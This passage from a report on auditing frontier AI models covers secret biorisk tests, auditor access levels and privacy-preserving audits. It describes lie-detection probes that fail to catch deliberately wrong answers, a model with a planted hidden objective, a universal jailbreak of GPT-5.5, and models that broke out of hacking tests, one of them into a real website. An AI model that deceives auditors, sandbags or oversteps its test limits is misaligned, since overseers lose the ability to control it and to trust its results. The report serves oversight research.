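- It keeps a holdout set, meaning questions it shares with nobody, and checks whether models do unexpectedly worse on them.
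- It adds canaries, the random markers described earlier, and looks for questions that have leaked.

Companies' own tests are usually harder to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on knowledge about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions required models to recall facts or to plan and reason, or whether the answers required a summary or fine technical detail. One sample question with the dangerous words blacked out would have helped.

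Ho and Berg also found that the same report set a threshold that makes no sense unless test scores can exceed 100 per cent. Anthropic had measured how much its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that baseline, or 125 per cent. The report didn't give the range of possible scores, though publishing it would have been of little use to a terrorist.

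At least one company uses outside tests as well as its own. The contents list of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes biology evaluations by SecureBio and by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, alongside OpenAI's own.

### Tests held by governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models on 95 hacking puzzles, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. Because AISI gave both models the same puzzles, these scores are easier to compare than scores from two companies' own tests. But the headline overstates the 2.8-point difference, because each score could be off by as much as nine points as a measure of general hacking ability, even if all 95 puzzles had been in the hardest group.

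The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over. A result from a range is easier to understand than a percentage on a quiz, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't. The significance of the result depends on the network's defences, whether anyone was watching for intruders and how much access the model had at the start. The institute can describe these conditions without revealing the route through the network. Outsiders could then judge how realistic the test was, but they couldn't check that the network worked as described.

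Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, the agency gives the company only high-level measures and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The auditor, rather than the developer, therefore holds the secret information, which is the reverse of an inspection at a company's office.

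This arrangement prevents Anthropic from training a model on the questions or choosing a flattering selection of them. It also gives control of the test to people who know which information is dangerous. However, outsiders can't check the questions, the scoring or the result, so they have to trust the agency's judgment and Anthropic's account of what the agency told it. If the agency published even just its overall conclusion and the model version it tested, outsiders would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's account.

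### What a tester can disclose without the questions

Readers can judge much of a test's quality without seeing the questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

- the threat that the test is meant to measure
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they drew out the model's abilities
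- the model's scores
- a human baseline or another point of comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

Testers can report who wrote a test's answer key and whether other specialists checked it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which two microbiologists write the grading rules, two more check them independently, and the team throws out five questions on which they disagree. Publishing these details shows that the testers looked for mistakes, and it doesn't reveal any questions.

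Grading matters most when a test asks for written answers. A report should state who or what marked the answers and how often the markers agreed. Some testers use another AI model to mark answers, and such a model can give higher marks to answers from related models. These testers should compare a sample of its marks with those of human experts.

To judge an expert baseline, readers need to know the experts' fields, how many took part, how long they had, whether they could use the internet and whether they had any reason to try hard. Rushed, unmotivated experts would get low scores, which would make the model look more dangerous by comparison.

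A sample question shows readers roughly how hard the test is, even with the pathogen's name and the key steps removed. The report should also indicate whether the sample is typical.

Elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, is the hardest part of a test to judge from outside. The same model can do much better with different instructions, more attempts, more time to reason or the use of tools, so a low score may reflect too little effort by the testers. Testers should also report whether the model's safeguards were on, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and a determined user may get around it. UK AISI describes a consensus in an international network of evaluators that reports should cover elicitation for each test separately.

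Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predated STREAM and were among the most detailed reports available. None gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or clearly stated which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Google's report left out expert scores that other researchers had already published. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The expert scores weren't hazardous, and Google could easily have included them.

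### Withheld details and outside statements

The AI industry has proposed its own rules for what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who may see it:

| Audience | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, a sample task, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and analysis, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
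| Only those who need to act on it | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

How much to publish depends partly on the result. If a test reveals a weakness that anyone could exploit, the forum would keep even the model's name from the public until the developer has fixed the problem. It also reports that some experts think a developer should publish more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because the details of the test are less likely to help anyone misuse a model that can't do much harm, and because this is the claim a company has most reason to exaggerate.

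The forum and STREAM differ on how much to publish about elicitation. The forum reserves the details for trusted networks, although it acknowledges that many experts want them published. STREAM requires a public list of the methods, with exceptions for sensitive details. STREAM's rule is better for anyone assessing a reassuring result, since weak elicitation is an obvious way to get one.

They also differ on what should happen when a company withholds something. Under the forum's tiers, trusted recipients see more than the public but have no duty to tell the public what they think of it. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous details without losing marks only if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement about them, called an attestation. An attestation resembles the redaction statements in METR's reviews, but it covers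 evidence that the company left out of its own report.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, suggests alternatives to publishing hazardous test questions. Evaluators could explain how they created and checked the dataset, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps provide artificial examples.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a company could meet the standard with a badly flawed test if it described the test well enough for readers to see the flaws. When the details are secret, readers depend on the independent party to notice the flaws.

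### A score of 60 per cent

A company might announce that its new model scored 60 per cent on a secret test of laboratory troubleshooting and call this reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues use the same figure to explain why a score means little without a comparison. A score of 60 per cent would suggest that the model is weak if the test were easy, but on a test like VCT it would be higher than any expert's.

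The company then reveals that human experts averaged 45 per cent. The result no longer looks reassuring, because the model appears to be better than the experts. But readers also need the number of questions to know whether the model's higher score could be due to chance.

If the test had 30 questions, the model answered 18 correctly. A 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for luck in which questions the testers included, runs from about 42 to 75 per cent, so the model might be no better than the experts. With 180 correct answers out of 300, the interval narrows to between 54 and 65 per cent, which is clearly above the experts' 45. ISED gives a similar example, in which 83 correct answers out of 100 give a range of 74 to 89 per cent.

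The experts' average is uncertain too. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62 per cent, with an interval from about 52 to 72. If the company had tested only a few, the experts' true average could be close to the model's score even on the longer test.

Finally, the company lets a government institute read the questions and the test records. The institute confirms that the answer key is sound and that the company tested the version it plans to release. It also reports that the model refused to answer 40 of the 300 questions, that the company marked those refusals as wrong, and that the testers gave the model one attempt at each question and no tools.

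| What readers know | What they can conclude from 60 per cent |
|---|---|
| Only the score | Almost nothing |
| Experts averaged 45 per cent | The model may be better than experts |
| The test had 30 questions | It may also be no better than they are |
| The test had 300 questions | It is probably better |
| The institute's statement | It got 69 per cent of the questions it answered, and could probably do better with tools |

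Of the 260 questions the model answered, it got 180 (69 per cent) right. If the refused questions were of similar difficulty, 69 per cent is a better estimate of how well the model would answer for someone who had defeated its safeguards. Readers therefore have good reason to reject the company's description of the result as reassuring, even though they have not seen any of the questions.

Readers can recalculate the confidence intervals and the 69 per cent in this example, but they must trust that the answer key is sound. They also cannot judge whether troubleshooting questions are a good measure of the danger unless the company describes the test in some detail.

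### What published biorisk tests establish

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risk by June 2025. They concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but did make the risk plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

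Secrecy causes part of the uncertainty. Ho and Berg could interpret the publicly described tests, but most of those were saturated. They knew so little about the others that they could "do little more than take what the labs say on trust". They accepted that some details might be hazardous, but doubted that this explained all the omissions. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

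Companies also rarely ran each other's private tests, so readers couldn't tell how an OpenAI model would have done on Anthropic's trial, even when the two companies' models were about equally capable in general.

Even a fully open test would not have settled the main question, because making a biological weapon takes equipment, materials and manual skill, and a written test measures none of these directly. Ho and Berg thought some sceptics overstated the importance of manual skill, but they agreed that answering the sceptics would probably require experiments in real laboratories.

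VCT was the main exception to the saturation they described. It requires practical knowledge that is hard to find online, and they considered it much more informative than WMDP. Leading models have since outscored every expert who took it, so the expert baseline no longer shows how much further the models have advanced. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) said that the next generation of tests would have to go beyond human expert performance. Without a human baseline, readers will find secret scores harder to interpret, and outside statements will matter more.

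### The case for a secret test held by a third party

Some evaluators argue that a secret test can be better evidence than a public one if someone other than the developer holds it. The developer then can't train its model on the questions to raise or lower the score, pick a convenient format, or quietly drop a test that went badly. ISED recommends holding back part of a test for this reason and says impartial third parties are well suited to do this. It adds that withholding a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

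The o3 case supports this argument. OpenAI's own report showed no progress on VCT, but an outside body that had the test questions found some.

One objection to a secret test is that outsiders have to trust its holder's judgment of its quality. Experts in a closed group can miss a flaw that an outsider would find quickly. Li and colleagues had at least two experts from different organisations check every WMDP question, yet the longest-answer trick still worked on the test.

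The third party may not be fully independent either. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of testing, although it discloses this and refuses any payment that depends on the results. It also needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* acknowledges that companies often define the scope of the testing. Even an excellent test can miss a danger that falls outside that scope. The paper also acknowledges that no rule requires companies to act on what evaluators find.

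Evaluators could reduce the need for trust without publishing hazardous questions. A second evaluator could answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the key and report how often its answers differed from the key. The test's owner could publish a hash commitment to the whole test before using it, to show later that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the score. When the test becomes too easy, the owner could publish the harmless questions and let outsiders look for faults that probably affected the withheld ones too.

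Each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely, so these checks suit virology troubleshooting better than classified weapons knowledge. For most tests, evaluators could also use both a public and a private set of questions, as Li and colleagues did. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the public questions, while the private ones show whether a model has merely learned the public answers. If a model's scores on the two sets diverge, readers will know that something is wrong, but they will need someone with access to the private questions to explain why.

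## How much access does a useful audit need?

A tester who sends a model secret questions still sees only its answers. Casper and colleagues argue that answers alone can't support a rigorous audit, however good the questions are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, usually escape the search.
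2. Queries test the whole product at once. When a request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it.
3. The choice of questions biases the result. A developer who knows the questions can also correct the answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.
4. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.
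5. A failed query says little about its cause, so the developer can do little except train the model on the failed examples.
6. Auditors who can inspect and modify the model, and read the records around it, have tools that ease all of these problems.

They conclude that auditors should have white-box access and access to documentation when a lot depends on the result, and should always state what access they had.

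In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for a pattern, but a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that claim.

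The argument shows that deeper access helps, but not how much. White-box auditors can also send queries, so they can hardly do worse than black-box auditors. Casper and colleagues also report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open-weight model. An auditor without white-box access can get some of its benefits in the same way.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should accept no less than black-box access. Auditors can observe a system's behavior by querying it and use the same methods on any model, while the owner exposes less than it would with deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

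### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie, and colleagues including Casper (2026) propose three access levels (AL).

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions without safety training, written reasoning, safety filters on or off | Training on the auditor's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, filter scores | Internal activity, custom training objectives, direct tests of the filters |
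| Information | System prompt, topics included in or left out of training, safeguards and their performance | Deployment settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or a release that depends on the result |

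The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give. Companies have often given less access than AL1 requires. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Embedded evaluators have since started work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may have changed that.

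Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A full description of the training data, for instance, may not help a black-box auditor find a hidden trigger. But they accept that one kind can sometimes partly make up for a lack of another. An auditor with little time can use word probabilities to get a precise estimate from fewer samples.

### An experiment with simulated auditors

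Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured these trades. Their auditors were probes, small neural networks that the researchers trained to do one audit task with whatever information they allowed. They varied three resources:

- access, from the model's output alone, through the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output
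- data, meaning the number of queries
- computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Spot lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

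The classifiers took five numbers as input and output yes or no. The language models had between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times, with different random choices each time.

### Where more queries can replace access

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's acceptance rates for two groups. A gap of 1 means the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. More queries reduced the probes' average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except in the smallest probes. Using larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

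If a fairness auditor splits *n* queries equally between two groups and compares their rates of yes answers, the standard error of the difference is at most 1/√*n*. That is 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. The auditor can estimate both rates from the model's outputs alone, and looking inside the model doesn't change them. A company that won't open its model to the auditor could therefore offer more queries instead, and the audit would lose little.

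### Where more queries can't replace access

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit one loan application and receive the decision on another. The researchers always chose a substitute response with the opposite answer but matching confidence, so that it looked ordinary.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the yes or no scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. A yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it, so the auditor would have to know the model's real answer already to detect manipulation.

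Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though that includes probes with almost no data. The value of access also depended on how the developer cheated. In a side experiment, the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite answer. The model was unsure about such inputs, so the raw score alone revealed the cheating almost every time. A developer who could also forge plausible hidden layers would be harder to catch than one using either method.

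### Lie detection in four language models

For the third task, the researchers used recorded conversations in which a language model judged whether a statement was true. A system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes saw the question and the reply but not that instruction. These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probes:

| Model | 100 replies, no hidden layers | 3,000 replies, no hidden layers | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
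|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Across the four models, audits using 3,000 replies and no hidden layers averaged 0.90, slightly less than audits using 100 replies and one hidden layer (0.92). But the layer helped far more than the extra replies on Qwen, about as much on Gemma, and less on Mistral. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

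Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The three access levels fit these results poorly, because AL2 includes word probabilities but not internal activity, which first appears in AL3. If the results hold more widely, an auditor looking for lies would gain most from seeing a single layer's activity and would need little else from AL3.

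The high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on other kinds, including some based on questions from WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge. In one, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model picked a different answer from the one it normally gave. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.67 on new ones. On the deliberately wrong answers, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more data often lowered their scores on new kinds of lie.

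Testers of dangerous capabilities especially want to detect when a model knows the answer but gives a different one. These probes could not reliably detect this, even with access to the model's hidden layers.

### Why the scores are a lower bound

For each combination of resources, Goyal and colleagues record the best result from the probe designs they tried. A better method might achieve more with the same access, data and computing power, so the scores are lower bounds on what an auditor can achieve, and a poor black-box score doesn't prove that black-box auditing must fail. Their contour charts slightly overstate performance because they show the best of 64 runs, selected using the test itself. The scores in the table above are averages, so they don't have this problem.

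The study also leaves out several of the tools that Casper and colleagues value most. It used probes to read the audited model's internal activity, but it didn't involve retraining the model, searching systematically for inputs that make it fail, or examining its training data.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, describes an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a flaw and challenge auditors to find it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can check the auditors' answers. Auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

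This is direct evidence for deeper access, but the result of a contest between a few teams also depends on their skill. The successful auditors had both the weights and the data, so the outcome alone can't show which they needed. If they succeeded mainly because of the data, a company could help auditors a great deal by sharing its data without exposing its weights.

### Secure rooms

Owners resist deeper access partly because a copy of the model might leak. Auditors can avoid this risk by inspecting the material on site. For example, if a company had trained a model on PaperTrail, the withdrawn set of scanned documents, an auditor could work in a secure room there, using the company's computers and leaving with only her notes. She could search the training records for PaperTrail files, examine the model and ask the staff about anything odd.

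An outside investigator can follow up whatever she finds, which is hard to do with the other methods. But her report shows only what she saw, and readers have to trust her account and trust that the records were complete. The main resource this method requires is skilled people's time. Outside investigators worked this way at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work for security reasons but doubt that foreign inspectors could do much of it soon. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues, but AI has no equivalent body. Governments may also suspect visiting inspectors of spying.

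### Queries run by the owner

The company could instead run the auditor's checks for her. It would send her a mock model and invented training records in the same format as the real ones. She would write a program to count the records whose hashes match PaperTrail files, test it on the invented records and send it to the company. The company would then run it on the real records and report the count.

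This takes little work beyond preparing the mock version and checking that her program doesn't extract secrets. But it proves only that the company reported a number. The company could run the program on a cleaned copy of the records, much as the dishonest developer in the manipulation task submits a response to a different input. She would have better evidence if she could watch the run or compare the records' hash with one published earlier.

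Companies already carry out some operations on closed models at outsiders' request. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API while keeping the weights on its servers. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had disclosed more about its training data than the outline in AL1.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, a process called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a secret model with secret questions. In the PaperTrail case it would work like this:

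1. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key, and the chip signs a statement of the key and the software.
2. The company and the auditor each check the statement. The company then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts 500 prompts that try to extract passport numbers.
3. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test.
4. It releases only the total, with a signed certificate that ties the total to the hashes of the model, the test program and the prompts.

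The certificate proves that this model got this result on this test, but not that the test was good or that the company sells the same model. To show that customers get the audited model, the company could also serve them from an enclave that checks the model's hash against the audited one and signs each reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built an enclave prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the prices in their results ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens), the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the enclave with an unprotected CPU. Even so, 500 replies of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours and cost less than $3.

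The model had to be compressed to fit in the enclave, and it scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. Newer hardware removes much of this difficulty. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects a model spread over several graphics processors, including the links between them.

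Evaluators have now used enclaves to test a commercial model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial in which staff from Anthropic and the UK institute used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or responses.

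"Frontier-class" is the description used by OpenMined, which makes the software that ran the test. Flash-Lite was a small model built for speed, and Google had stronger ones. The test still answers Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 doubt about whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

Everyone involved must trust the hardware maker. They could repeat the test on chips from several makers so that each party can rely on the certificate it trusts, but then a flaw in any one chip could expose both the model and the questions.

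### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. When the PaperTrail auditor sends a prompt, the company returns the reply and a proof that the committed weights produced it. She can check the proof without seeing the weights. This tells her that the company didn't substitute a safer model, but nothing about how it trained the real one.

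These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed one system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Producing the proof took 388.3 seconds, and checking it took 2.36 seconds. *Sable* (2026) compares zkLLM with newer systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, while FlashProve, which also hides the weights, takes 0.56 trillionths. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference.

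Suppose the company's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and the auditor wants proofs for 300 answers of 1,000 tokens. At zkLLM's rate, the proofs would take about ten and a half days on one processor. At FlashProve's rate, they would take less than five hours. That is fast enough for an audit, though too slow to prove the answer to every customer's question.

A check can take less computation if the company accepts that each one will disclose some of the model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the company commit to every step of a computation and then reveal a small part that the checker asks for. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. However, checking one part gives less certainty than proving the whole computation.

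Proofs about training would be more useful for determining what PaperTrail left in the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so at that speed an auditor could only check samples. No company appears to have publicly used a zero-knowledge proof to support a safety claim about a closed frontier model.

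### Harm caused by audits

Deeper access raises the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model's internal signals might reveal its design or even some of its weights. Tlaie and Farrell list dangers to remote audits, from a carelessly stored password to espionage by a foreign state. People who evaluate several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

Casper and colleagues reply that companies already run similar risks with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They also point out that it isn't always obvious which information would let someone reconstruct a model. They therefore suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else settle the dispute.

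In 2026 audits also harmed outsiders. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had let models reach real systems during hacking tests. Both were using versions with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access but hadn't clearly specified how they could use it. It found 19 events outside the test's limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another company's. It noticed the problem three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

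The other partner, a security company called Irregular, meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. A model then broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its outside testing, covering when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards, how to monitor a test, and when to stop it. In October, UK AISI described security changes to its own evaluations and the work still to do. Such precautions are reasonable, but they may slow outside tests and exclude small auditors who can't afford the security.

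The danger in these tests came from what the models were free to do, and the testers didn't need to see inside them. AL1, the lowest of the three access levels, already includes versions without safety training and the power to switch off filters, so stricter limits on white-box access would not have prevented either intrusion. Goyal and colleagues had much deeper access when they looked for lies, but they ran recorded conversations through the models, so the models could not act.

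## Should an audit depend on the owner's consent?

Outsiders usually need a company's permission to audit its private models, because the company holds the weights and the records. With permission, auditors can get deep access faster than any legislature could require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and about a month later the company announced employee-like access for six METR staff. The owner also knows its material well enough to tell which details would help an attacker.

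An owner who gives permission can choose the auditor, the questions and the timing. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way past the model's safeguards, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. As Shakeel Hashim complained in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A legal right of access would have let the institute finish the check whether or not OpenAI agreed.

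Owners can also withdraw consent. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Governments have since regulated social media more, while the data needed to judge whether the rules work has become harder to get.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

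Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the main working model of access without consent. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Paragraph 12 lets researchers collect publicly visible data, such as posts. Paragraph 4 lets them request data that only the company holds, such as the results of its experiments on users.

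The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions for getting a company's internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a freelance journalist can't qualify. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. A regulator then grants them "vetted researcher" status for one project. The project must study either systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children, or the company's efforts to reduce those risks.

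The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply to the regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in their own country or in the country where the service is established.
2. The coordinator in the service's country decides within 80 working days, though it can extend this. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the dates and the safeguards.
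3. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information.
4. The coordinator rules on the objection. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator doesn't have to take part.
5. The researchers get the data and later publish their results.

Mediation could add up to 65 working days to researchers' wait. The company has 5 days to request it, the two sides have 20 to appoint a mediator and begin, and the talks can last 40. With the initial 80, the total is 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting the time spent on the objection itself.

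The coordinator also decides how the researchers access the data. For sensitive material, it can require a secure processing environment, similar to those proposed for pathogen data. Its operator must log what the researchers do and give them enough computing power for the project. The company can't add its own conditions, such as forbidding standard analysis software.

### What the requests have produced

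Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that a Commission official had acknowledged that nobody had yet obtained access.

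No requests for vetted access had yet been approved by mid-September, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, recorded in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results. But AlgorithmWatch itself said only that it had requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a search, in the first week of the new rules. Weller's account is later and more specific, so that request was probably still pending.

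DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a refused application for TikTok data. The team applied on the day the application portal opened, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven criteria, including commercial independence and data security. Newcomers with less preparation will probably struggle too.

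Part of the problem is that one office, the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) shows that the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Companies are also supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial, so applicants have to guess what they can ask for.

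The rule on public data has achieved more. The Commission has fined X, and Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas. The decision confirms that a platform can't use high prices to keep researchers out or contractually ban them from scraping (automatically collecting) public data.

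Article 40 of the DSA will start to apply to OpenAI in January 2027. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The designation was based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system".

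Researchers could then ask how ChatGPT chooses its sources or request the results of tests on new features. They probably couldn't use Article 40 to inspect the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, because it wasn't part of the designated service.

### AI law in Europe

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's Article 40. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) objected that the Act gives neither academics nor campaign groups a right to see models or data. They asked the EU to add such a right and to open the DSA's data access to non-profit groups and investigative journalists.

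The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators and, except in unusual cases, not to delay publication by more than 30 working days.

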